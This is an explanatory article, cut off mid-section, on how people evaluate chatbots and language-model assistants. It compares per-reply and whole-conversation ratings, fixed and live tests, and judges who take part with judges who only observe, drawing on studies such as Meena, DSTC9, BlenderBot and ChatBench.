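# Turn-level and dialogue-level human evaluation of conversational AI, and the problem of users judging their own conversations

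## What is scored, on what material, and by whom

Conversational AI is software that talks with people in ordinary language. It includes the chatbots university teams built for competitions in the late 2010s, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and the large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) behind today's general-purpose assistants. To find out whether such a system is good, or better than an earlier version, developers mostly ask people. A program can check whether a booking went through, but open conversation is harder to check automatically because good replies vary so much. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out in *ACUTE-EVAL* that "What are you doing tonight?" has many sensible answers with hardly a word in common. Counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

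Human evaluators can talk to the system, or they can rate a reply or a conversation. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that the same person can do both. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises when one person does both, because the score then depends on the system and also on what that person asked, how she phrased it and how easily she is pleased.

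### One conversation, four scores

Suppose Maya is cooking dinner for six. She asks an assistant for a main course and mentions that one guest cannot eat nuts. The assistant suggests a mushroom risotto, with quantities for six. She asks for a dessert, and it suggests an almond tart. Maya reminds it, a bit sharply, about the nuts. It apologises and offers a lemon posset that she can make the day before. Then she asks for a shopping list. The list is complete and sorted by supermarket aisle, but near the bottom it includes flaked almonds to sprinkle on the posset.

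A reader who sees only Maya's reminder and the reply to it gives that reply 5 out of 5 because it is polite and fixes the problem. Maya scores each reply as it arrives, giving 4, 1, 5 and 4, an average of 3.5. She skims the shopping list and misses the almonds. Another reader goes through the whole transcript and gives the conversation 2 because the assistant twice put nuts on the menu of someone who cannot eat them. Asked at the end to score the whole conversation, Maya gives it 4 because she got a menu she likes in five minutes.

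All four scores are honest judgments, but a company that published the 5 would give a very different impression from a rival that published the 2.

### Three separate choices

Deriu and colleagues define a *turn* as one or more utterances from one speaker, and an *exchange* as two consecutive turns by different speakers. Maya's conversation has eight turns, or four exchanges. Other authors count a message and its answer as one turn. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction with language models, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write a conversation as q₁, r₁, …, q_T, r_T, where turn t includes both the user's input q_t and the response r_t, so Maya's has four turns. "A six-turn conversation" may therefore mean three exchanges or six, depending on the paper. On either count, a *turn-level rating* is a score for one system response. A *dialogue-level rating* is one score, or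 one comparison, for a whole conversation.

Besides choosing between those two units, the designer of a test has to choose the material. In *static evaluation* (many papers write "offline"), people judge responses or conversations that already exist. In *live evaluation* ("online" or "interactive"), they judge a system while or just after talking to it. The survey by Li, Shen and colleagues defines the difference formally. A static test supplies a fixed set of conversation histories h_t. In an interactive test, the next user message depends on the history and the reply just given, which they write as q_{t+1} ~ P(· | h_t, r_t). If the assistant had offered Maya a fruit salad instead of the almond tart, she would have had nothing to complain about and the conversation would have gone differently, but nobody can tell from the transcript how. A test with several turns can still be static. MT-Bench,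 a well-known set of 80 two-turn tasks for language models, largely counts as static in their scheme.

A *participant-judge*, or first-party evaluator, holds the conversation as the user and also rates it. An *observer-judge*, or third-party evaluator, rates a conversation they took no part in.

Researchers often treat these choices as one. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) describes static evaluation as showing outsiders an excerpt in which only the last utterance comes from the system, and interactive evaluation as having one person be both user and evaluator. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) likewise pairs "online" with first-party judges and "offline" with third-party ones. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses both methods. Crowdworkers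 compared pairs of replies to a fixed context, and people also rated the bots after chatting with them for at least three turns. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers marked every reply while they chatted and gave the bot scores from 1 to 5 at the end.

But these pairings are not fixed. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of judge in the 2018 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university chatbot teams. For most of the year, ordinary Alexa customers chatted with the bots, and Alexa then asked them how they felt about speaking with that bot again. Their ratings decided which bots reached the final. At the final, one person talked to the bot while three others observed and judged independently. The conversation ended when a majority of the three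 wanted it to, and each of them then rated it from one to five stars.

*AttuneBench*, a test of emotional intelligence in language models, uses the opposite mixture, in which participants judge fixed material. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had eleven people hold 200 conversations with models whose names they did not know. During a conversation, participants could tag any turn with a shift in their own mood. Afterwards, with the transcript at hand, they answered questions about the whole conversation. For each turn, they also recorded what the model had done and what they would have liked it to do, and compared the original reply with an alternative and with one they had written themselves. They could no longer change the conversation, but unlike outside readers, they remembered having it.

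| Material and judge | One response | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, observer-judge | Ghandeharioun and colleagues: crowdworkers compare two replies to one context | Li, Weston and Roller: readers compare two finished conversations |
| Fixed, participant-judge | Lubrano and colleagues: users go back over each reply | Lubrano and colleagues: users answer questions with the transcript at hand |
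| Live, participant-judge | Smith and colleagues: users mark each reply as it comes | Khatri and colleagues: Alexa customers rate the chat they have just left |
| Live, observer-judge | Invented case: Maya's flatmate scores each reply over her shoulder | Khatri and colleagues: three judges listen in at the final |

### Scales, agreement, sensitivity and validity

Judges mostly give either Likert ratings or pairwise comparisons. A *Likert rating* is a score on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. A *pairwise comparison* is a choice between two responses, or two conversations, from different systems. Likert ratings are quick to collect, but people use the scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. To account for this, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, build a record of each user's past scores, including what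 has tended to raise a reply from 3 to 4 for that user, and use it to predict the user's next rating. A pairwise comparison avoids the problem because the judge only has to say which is better. But the result is relative, so an even split of votes doesn't show whether both systems are excellent or both are dreadful.

*Agreement* is how far different judges give the same item the same score, beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

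α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement to expect if the scores had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

In the smallest example in that text, two judges, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. The items could be chatbot replies, with 1 meaning "good". Meg and Owen differ on four of the ten, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 4/10 = 0.40. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the chance that two marks drawn at random from all twenty differ. Fourteen of the marks are zeros and six are ones, so D_e = 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. It is close to zero because Meg and Owen matched on 60% of the items, and they would match on about 56% by chance.

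Raw matching can mislead even more. Suppose Meg had marked one reply good and Owen none. They would match on nine of the ten replies, but D_o and D_e would both be 0.1, so alpha would be 0. When nearly all of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, a low alpha may only mean that the replies varied little in quality.

For Likert ratings, a small disagreement should count for less than a large one, and some versions of alpha allow for this. The interval version squares the distance between two scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Krippendorff computes several versions on the same data, in which four judges score twelve items from 1 to 5, with a few scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 when the scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as interval values. Researchers who report alpha should therefore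 state which version they used.

Social scientists commonly want an alpha of 0.8 or more, and draw only tentative conclusions from anything between 0.667 and 0.8. Ratings of chatbots can fall far below that. Svikhnushina and Pu gave finished conversations with empathetic chatbots to outside readers, three to each rating task, and got alphas from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. They suspect that the question is subjective, but alpha could also be low because the readers were careless. When participants judge their own conversations, alpha cannot be calculated in this way, because it needs at least two scores and only one person had each conversation.

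*Sensitivity* is how readily a method detects a real difference between two systems with a given amount of data. Suppose judges prefer system A to system B in 60 of 100 pairwise comparisons. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would still occur nearly 6% of the time, just over the customary 5% limit, so a careful researcher would not declare a winner. With the same 60% preference in 200 comparisons, the figure drops to about 0.6%. A more sensitive method needs fewer judgments to reach a clear answer, and so costs less. Most claims about sensitivity concern *system-level results*, which compare systems after averaging over many conversations. Averaging reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks but does not remove a bias they all share.

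*Validity* is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, and high agreement between judges does not guarantee it. Li, Weston and Roller tested thirteen wordings of their comparison questions. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of judges gave the most common answer. When they asked judges to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to say which was more interesting, 86.7% did. Each wording got about 20 answers on one hand-picked pair of conversations, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. They kept the wordings with the highest agreement, but warned that people may agree and still not understand a question as the researcher intended. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* When outsiders read transcripts and rated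 subjective qualities, many of the separate ratings collapsed into one general impression of quality. A "trust" rating may then contain very little information about trust. Maya's 4 raises the same worry, because it is a fair measure of whether she is content but a poor measure of whether her guest will be safe.

### Two things that "self-play" can mean

The term "self-play" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. One program can play both sides of a game such as Go, and so easily produce many games. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a 2018 survey, gives this origin and notes that self-play is harder to apply to conversation because the two parties often have different roles, unlike Go players.

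Dialogue researchers have adapted self-play in different ways. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 100 ten-turn conversations per bot by feeding each bot's replies back to it as input, then scored them automatically. Li, Weston and Roller also had systems talk to themselves, but asked people to compare the resulting "self-chats". More recently, *METRO* (2026), a study of persuasion and bargaining, uses "self-play evaluation" more broadly to mean pairing the system with a simulated counterpart that has its own personality trait and decision-making style.

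From here on, *self-chat* means a conversation that a system holds with a copy of itself. Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about self-chats because no human takes part to steer them. *Participant-judge* means a person who both talks with the system and judges the conversation, so her score mixes the two roles. A newcomer who meets the word "self-chat" in a discussion of user ratings could easily take it to mean a participant-judge's conversation.

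### What researchers actually used

Finch and Choi went through 20 papers on open-domain chatbots published since 2018, chosen mainly from leading venues. They counted 17 that used automated metrics, 16 that used static human evaluation and 2 that used interactive evaluation. Only one paper used both static and interactive evaluation, and none used all three. (The counts are slightly off. The survey has only two papers without any human evaluation, which leaves 18 with some, but its tally of protocols accounts for 17. One more static paper would not change the picture.)

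The papers also differed in the qualities they rated, using 21 different names, 11 of which appeared in only one paper each. Nine papers rated fluency, the most common quality, but they used four different scales: 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Finch and Choi compared the definitions, found that many of the names covered the same thing, and reduced the list to eight. For instance, what one paper called "readability" another called "grammaticality".

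The survey's sample of twenty hand-picked papers is small, and its definition of static evaluation, with a single system reply at the end of an excerpt, favours the kind of test that can hide a system's habit of repeating itself. Two years later, Smith and colleagues described having a person talk to a model and then rate that conversation as the standard setup. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's 2 papers out of 20, unless practice had changed quickly or they had different papers in mind. Research on conversational recommenders has lately moved back towards outside raters. Müller and colleagues write that recent work relies more and more on crowdworkers or language models to rate finished transcripts.

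## Scoring single responses to a fixed context

In most of the static tests in Finch and Choi's survey, researchers take the opening of a conversation (the context, or history), have each system write the next response, and average the turn-level ratings that observers give each system's responses.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, used this method at Google to test Meena, a chatbot they trained on social media conversations. They collected 1,477 contexts of one to three turns. Some were stock openers such as "How are you?", and others came from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that try to pass as human. In one context, A asks whether B likes movies, B says mostly sci-fi, and A asks for a favourite. The chatbot has to supply B's answer. Five crowdworkers judged whether each answer made sense in context and, if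 it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A system's score, called SSA, is the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies.

The second question, about specificity, lowers the scores of chatbots that give sensible but vague replies. The team built a dummy called GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft trained on Reddit conversations. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

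The method has hardly changed since. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional scriptwriters to write conversations of about eleven messages on matters such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. At each point in a conversation, they hid the next line and had various language models write one instead. Five annotators saw the history, the writer's line and a model's line, without knowing which line was the model's. They compared the two lines in content and style, and judged whether the model's line was a reasonable continuation. The team collected ratings of 30,715 lines.

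### What a fixed context is good for

Every system responds to the same context, so none can score higher because it had an easier conversation, as could happen in a live test. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) excludes head-to-head comparisons of single responses from its study of live conversations. Two responses are comparable only if they follow the same history, and conversations with two different bots don't share a history.

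Several people can also score the same item, so researchers can measure their agreement. Agreement was low for Meena, with an alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Subasic and colleagues also found low agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

Because the items stay the same, researchers can also vary how people score them. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, gave the same 50 conversations, with replies from three chatbots, to four groups of 40 crowdworkers. One group used a six-point Likert scale. Another gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, knowing that a human reply to the same context counted as 100. The second group agreed more closely about coherence, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement)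 of 0.92 against 0.77. But its scores for coherence and readability had a correlation of 0.79, while the Likert scores for the two were almost uncorrelated. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the 100 acted as an anchor. If so, the anchor produced part of the extra agreement.

Developers can also reuse the contexts to test each new version. Adiwardana and colleagues ran the static test seven times on one version of Meena, with new replies each time, and the SSA had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. So a gap of two or three points between two versions could easily be chance. But new replies need new judgments, which cost money, and a public set of contexts may end up in the training data of later models.

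### What it leaves out

Suppose a researcher cuts off Maya's conversation just after her sharp reminder about the nuts and has several assistants reply. A careful assistant would never have suggested an almond tart, but it now has to apologise for one, as does a careless assistant. Both will probably apologise and offer a nut-free dessert, and both will get a 5. The scores don't reflect the difference between them because neither assistant wrote the turn that suggested the tart.

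Static tests also don't measure how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In a real conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so a wrong guess in the second message can spoil the fifth. In a static test, the researcher scores the reply and discards it, so it has no effect on the next item's history.

Scoring single responses also misses repetition and contradiction across turns. A bot that ends every reply with "And what do you do for fun?" looks friendly in any one of them. If a bot claims to be a nurse in one reply and a pilot three replies later, a judge who sees only one of the two can't notice the contradiction. The test can check whether a reply fits the conversation history, but another writer wrote the bot's earlier lines, so it can't check whether the bot is consistent with its own replies.

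A fixed context also leaves out the user's reaction. In a live conversation, Maya could point out the nuts, rephrase her request, ask for something else or give up. If the assistant asks a sensible question, such as whether the guest can eat seeds, it never gets an answer, and the judge has to guess how it would have used one.

None of this would matter much if the systems with the best single responses also held the best conversations. Sometimes they do.

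### Chatbots over one reply and over thirty turns

Finch and colleagues ran a pilot to choose bots for their study. They picked six from the research literature, requiring each to be state of the art at a task such as using knowledge or showing empathy. Ten students chatted with the bots for 30 turns at a time (15 messages from each side) and rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Four bots averaged between 3.3 and 4.1 and went on to the full study. DukeNet, built to bring facts into its replies, averaged 1.9 over nine conversations, and CEM, designed for empathy, averaged 1.1 over twelve.

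Finch and colleagues dropped both bots because they couldn't hold a satisfying conversation, despite "reasonable single-turn response generation capabilities". That is their own judgment, and the pilot has no turn-level ratings to compare with the 1.9 and the 1.1. The pilot is also tiny, but a small sample is enough to judge a bot that gets the lowest possible mark in nearly every conversation. Both bots had passed for state of the art before people talked to them at length.

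Besides the static test, the Meena team had crowdworkers chat with each bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and answer the same two questions about each reply. They also evaluated humans on both tests, using replies that crowdworkers wrote to the fixed contexts and conversations between company volunteers.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, fixed contexts | 62% | 39% | 51% |
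| DialoGPT, live chats | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| People, fixed contexts | 94% | 69% | 82% |
| People, live chats | 97% | 75% | 86% |

Individual versions of Meena also scored about the same in both tests. The best version without extra filtering got 72% in live conversation, and the full version got 79%. So for these bots and these two questions, using fixed contexts lost very little information.

DialoGPT's developers had reported near-human results on single responses, yet here it scores more than 30 points below people in both tests. The Meena test used longer contexts and different questions, either of which could explain the discrepancy.

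Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, cite earlier work by two of them that may reconcile these results. In that work, Meena matched people when judges rated individual responses, but not when they rated whole conversations. Adiwardana and colleagues moved from fixed contexts to live conversations but still had judges rate one response at a time. If a bot's worst faults only show over a whole conversation, a live test that scores each reply separately could also miss many of them.

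### From a dataset to real users: DSTC9

Mehri and colleagues used one track of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), a research competition, to move chatbots from static data to real users. In the first part, teams wrote responses to contexts from Topical-Chat, a large collection of conversations between people about set topics. The organisers picked the same 100 contexts for every system, and three crowdworkers rated each response. The average scores of the 33 entries ranged from 3.88 to 4.28 out of 5. All but two scored at least 4.03, and three tied for first place.

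For the second part, the organisers put nine entries and two of their own baselines on a website and spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements to attract users. They did not pay the users because they thought paid users tend to do the minimum. After removing offensive conversations, they had 4,651 and kept the 2,960 with at least four exchanges. The ranking relied on crowdworkers rather than the users. The crowdworkers read each conversation afterwards and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. They also answered questions that make no sense for a single response, such as whether the system recovered from its errors and whether its replies were varied.

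This time the averages ran from 3.60 to 4.15. Mehri and colleagues note that this spread is wider than in the first part, and conclude that live conversations give a better picture of what a system can do. That seems plausible, but the spread alone doesn't prove it, because the two parts had different entries and questions, and one of the organisers' own baselines got the lowest score. The top two systems in the live ranking, both from the same team, had also tied for first in the static one. So the static test did identify the winners, though it didn't separate them from a third system.

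Conversation length may be the more interesting result. Users averaged 12.4 and 13.5 turns with the two best systems and 5.8 with the worst. Across all eleven, the rank correlation between average length and the crowdworkers' score was 0.94. Nobody had asked the users to stay, so length is evidence of what they thought of the system, which a static test can't collect. But the crowdworkers could see how long each conversation was, and may have scored long ones higher for their length alone. The organisers also left out the 1,691 conversations with fewer than four exchanges, more than a third of the total. Some of those users were probably clicking idly, but others may have left because the bot was bad.

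### The same task, all at once or bit by bit

Researchers can run a cleaner comparison with today's language models, because a program can check the answers to many of the tasks. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

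A second language model played the user and chose which fact to reveal next. Fifteen models were tested on the six kinds of task, which included writing code, querying a database and summarising documents. Ten runs of each instruction in each condition produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Programs did most of the scoring, and no human judges rated the replies. On tasks with a right answer, a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave that answer, so the models often had several tries.

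Every model still did worse on every task when it received the instructions piece by piece, and the average loss was 39%. To check whether splitting the instructions had garbled them, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at about 95% of the original, so the wording explains little of the drop.

The models lost more consistency than ability. Each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of the ten) got only 16% worse, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, guess at missing details, and then stick to what they had written. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause this.

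Translation was an exception. Two models translated a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time about as well as all at once, presumably because later sentences hardly change the translation of earlier ones. Laban and colleagues think many multi-turn benchmarks overestimate models because they, too, let a model treat each follow-up more or less as a separate task.

They also believe that real conversations would go worse than their simulated ones, since the simulated user always ends up supplying everything the model needs. This could be wrong, because the simulated user only gives the next fact and never points out one the model has forgotten. A real person might, which could correct some of the failures. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept the drop but attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and what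 models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. On either account, a test that gives the full request at the start would miss the problem.

Newer models still show this loss. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the losses ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Grok had the highest single-turn score but not the smallest loss. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' question threads, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9.

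Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate its last reply. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average gain over all tasks was only 0.027, because some replies improved and others got worse. Models calling software tools did much better without their old replies, and models writing code did worse, perhaps because the old replies held useful work.

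Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, since a model rarely writes the same thing twice. To allow for this, the team also had Qwen3-14B redo the last reply in 40 selected conversations with its history unchanged. Replies based on the edited histories scored 0.36 higher than these. This is good evidence that a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse, at least on these tasks. A fixed context written by someone else removes that effect, along with any benefit the model would get from its own good replies.

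### Questions that users bring themselves

A fixed context can mislead even when one turn is enough, because the researcher chose the question. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, compared six systems that take spoken questions and answer in text. They recruited 484 people and told them to ask aloud whatever they would expect a voice assistant to handle. For each question, participants read answers from two unnamed systems and picked the better one, which gave 7,500 votes in all. The researchers also tested the systems on 20 existing benchmarks, with tasks such as recognising emotions, accents and sarcasm.

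Users most preferred a simple pipeline that turns speech into text and passes it to Llama 3, a text-only language model, over systems including GPT-4o, which did best on the benchmarks. No benchmark's ranking closely matched the users'. The highest rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.33, which, if there are no ties, means that the benchmark and the users agreed on the order of 10 of the 15 pairs of systems. Together, the benchmarks explained about 30% of the variation in preferences.

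The reason seems to be that people mostly asked ordinary questions, such as what a galaxy is, and cared about how detailed and helpful the answer was. Hardly any of that depends on recognising a sarcastic tone. The best single predictor was a test of guessing the speaker's age, but every system did worse than random guessing on it, so it is unlikely to measure anything users want. With only six systems, any such correlation is unreliable. Although Li, Held and colleagues call their test interactive, each vote concerned one question and one pair of answers, with no follow-up, so their result is about the choice of questions and does not cover what happens later in a conversation. They note that popular benchmarks do track users' votes well for text-only models.

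*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) kept the questions fixed but let participants ask the chatbot anything, in any way. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark for language models. Each participant answered some questions alone and others with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. This produced 7,336 conversations. The researchers also put each question to the models directly, 50 times each.

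The models' accuracy differed by 25 percentage points when they answered alone. When people used the models to answer, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. Across questions, a model's accuracy alone had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation would have been around 0.9 if the two had measured the same thing.

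The conversations show why, since only 34% of them followed the pattern the benchmark assumes, in which the user more or less copies out the question, gets an answer and submits it. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone got right every time. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. Most of these users had opened with something other than the benchmark's question, often a vaguer one that left out a necessary detail. But users of Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions, partly because they noticed some of its mistakes, and worse on 39%.

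ChatBench scores the person's final answer, so the result doesn't depend on how easily that person is pleased, but it does depend on how well they ask. Some of GPT-4o's shortfall is therefore due to its users, though some may also be due to GPT-4o, which could have asked for the missing detail. It has no need to ask when a benchmark always supplies the whole question.

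## Rating live conversations turn by turn or at the end

ChatBench could score live conversations by checking the answer each participant submitted. Most conversations have no answer to check, so researchers have to ask people what they thought, and decide when to ask and whether to show them one system or two.

### What the judge does

When Maya has to rate each reply before she can write again, she judges the risotto reply before the assistant suggests an almond tart, so the later suggestion can't affect that score. She also has to stop and think about the assistant after every message, which people don't normally do while cooking.

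When Maya chooses at every turn, each of her messages goes to two assistants. Their replies appear together, unnamed and in random order. The reply she picks joins the conversation, and the other disappears. Both assistants then receive the same conversation so far and her next message, and both answer again. After four messages she has made four choices. The transcript may contain two replies from each assistant, a mix that neither would have produced alone.

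A rating at the end lets Maya talk without interruption, but the researcher gets one score instead of four, and it depends on what Maya remembers.

To compare finished conversations, researchers collect some with assistant A and some with assistant B, then show a judge one of each side by side and ask which assistant was better. The judge is usually someone who talked to neither. Because transcripts can be reused, ten conversations with each assistant make up to 100 different pairs, but the result is still based on only 20 conversations, however many people read them.

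### Five methods on four chatbots

Smith and colleagues ran all four procedures on the same chatbots and added a fifth, in which readers compared two self-chats. In the live conversations, crowdworkers played a character from a two-sentence description. Each conversation opened with "Hi!", and each side spoke six times. Judges were asked which partner or reply they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. When people talked to a single chatbot, the ticks for each reply and the scores at the end came from the same conversations, so the two sets of ratings are not fully independent.

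The chatbots all came from the BlenderBot family. BlenderBot 3B has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers trained it on Reddit comments, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on purpose-built conversations, and required each reply to be at least 20 tokens (word pieces) long. The other three chatbots each differed from it in one way. One had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit comments but not fine-tuned.

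The table gives the share of comparisons that BlenderBot 3B won on the preference question. Where people rated only one chatbot at a time, Smith and colleagues simulated comparisons by repeatedly drawing a rating of each chatbot at random and counting how often BlenderBot 3B's was higher.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against 90M | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
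| Tick for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Two finished conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |

Choosing at every turn separated the fine-tuned chatbot from the untuned one far better than any other method, but its 49% on the size comparison was no better than chance. Scores at the end did best on size, with 60% on preference, 66% on sounding human and 64% on interest. For reply length, comparing finished conversations did slightly better on preference than choosing at every turn, and both did much better than the methods that show people one chatbot at a time.

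Comparing two chatbots on all three questions took about 9 hours of crowdworkers' time with single-chatbot ratings and about 17 with choices at every turn. The single-chatbot ratings took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions at once. The choices at every turn took 5.7 hours on average for each pair of chatbots and each question, and the comparisons of finished conversations took 6.0.

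### Why no method won throughout

Smith and colleagues think that each method suits a different kind of fault. The untuned chatbot often writes replies that don't follow from what the person just said. Someone taking part in the conversation notices this immediately, particularly when a sensible reply appears beside it. Someone reading a stranger's small talk may not notice, and a person who sees only the untuned chatbot has nothing to compare it with. Differences in length, by contrast, are obvious when two whole transcripts are side by side. The large and small models write equally sensible replies of similar length, so the difference in any one reply is tiny and may only add up over a conversation.

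The reasons workers typed after each choice fit this account. Those who chose the fine-tuned chatbot over the untuned one often used words such as "flows" and "contradicts", and those who chose the chatbot with the minimum length often used "information" and "detailed". But this account came after the results, and there was only one pair of chatbots for each kind of difference. Smith and colleagues say they would need many more pairs.

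The judges also differed between the methods. Those choosing at every turn took part in the conversations, while those comparing finished conversations only observed them. The gap between 93% and 70% therefore mixes the effect of judging single replies with the effect of taking part. If Smith and colleagues are right about why the untuned chatbot stood out, taking part explains much of the gap.

They also mixed the methods, using one per-turn choice rating for every five self-chat comparison ratings. With this mix, BlenderBot 3B won 80%, 54% and 69% on preference in the three contests. These results are close to those from self-chats alone, and recover only three points of the large advantage that per-turn choice had on fine-tuning.

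The single-chatbot scores also varied by day, perhaps because different people were rating. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by running all four chatbots at the same time. A researcher who compares a new chatbot's score from May with an old score from January doesn't have that protection.

### What counts as a win

The 93% in the table is not the share of replies that people preferred, which was 80%. The difference comes from how Smith and colleagues turned six choices into a result for a conversation. If system A wins x turns and system B wins y, there are three ways to count:

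- The linear win rate is x / (x + y).
- The squared win rate is x² / (x² + y²).
- The winner-takes-all rate gives the whole conversation to whichever system won more turns.

If system A wins 4 of 6 turns, it gets 4/6 = 67% on the linear count, 16/(16 + 4) = 80% on the squared count and 100% under winner-takes-all. The researcher then averages each score over all conversations.

The rule can change the result. If A wins two conversations by 4 turns to 2 and loses a third by 1 to 5, each system has won 9 of the 18 turns, so A's linear rate is 50%. Its squared rate is 55%. Under winner-takes-all, its rate is 67%, because the heavy loss counts no more than either narrow win.

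Smith and colleagues got a win rate for the fine-tuned chatbot over the untuned one of 80% on all turns, 82% after leaving out the first reply, 88% after squaring and 93% under winner-takes-all. On a plain count of replies, choosing at every turn still separates the two chatbots more clearly than comparing finished conversations, but by 82% to 70%. For reply length, the plain count gives 67%, well below the 77% from comparing finished conversations, and the near-tie in the table disappears.

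A higher win rate does not make a method more sensitive. Instead of five results per conversation, winner-takes-all leaves only one, which luck can easily sway. Smith and colleagues split their data into slices of 45 minutes of worker time and measured how much the win rate varied between them. For the size comparison, the standard deviation was 8 points when they counted every turn and 24 points under winner-takes-all. They went back to counting every turn when they estimated how many hours of work each method needed for a statistically significant result.

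The researchers left out the first reply partly because it is mostly a greeting. BlenderBot 3B won only 26% of first replies against the smaller model on the preference question, apparently because it says "Hi" back less often. That reason is reasonable, but they also left the reply out because doing so raised the win rate of the chatbot they expected to be better. This is harmless where hardly anyone would doubt the expectation, as with fine-tuning. It matters in the size comparison, because an earlier test on self-chats had found no significant difference between the large and small models. If the two are equally good, the 49% from choosing at every turn is correct and the 60% from scores at the end is wrong.

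### One best reply, or every acceptable one

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) object that researchers usually don't know in advance which system should win. Their study at Amazon assumes no ranking and fixes the number of turns beforehand. They built four chatbots on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three had 1.5 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on different sets of conversations. The fourth was a smaller version of one of these.

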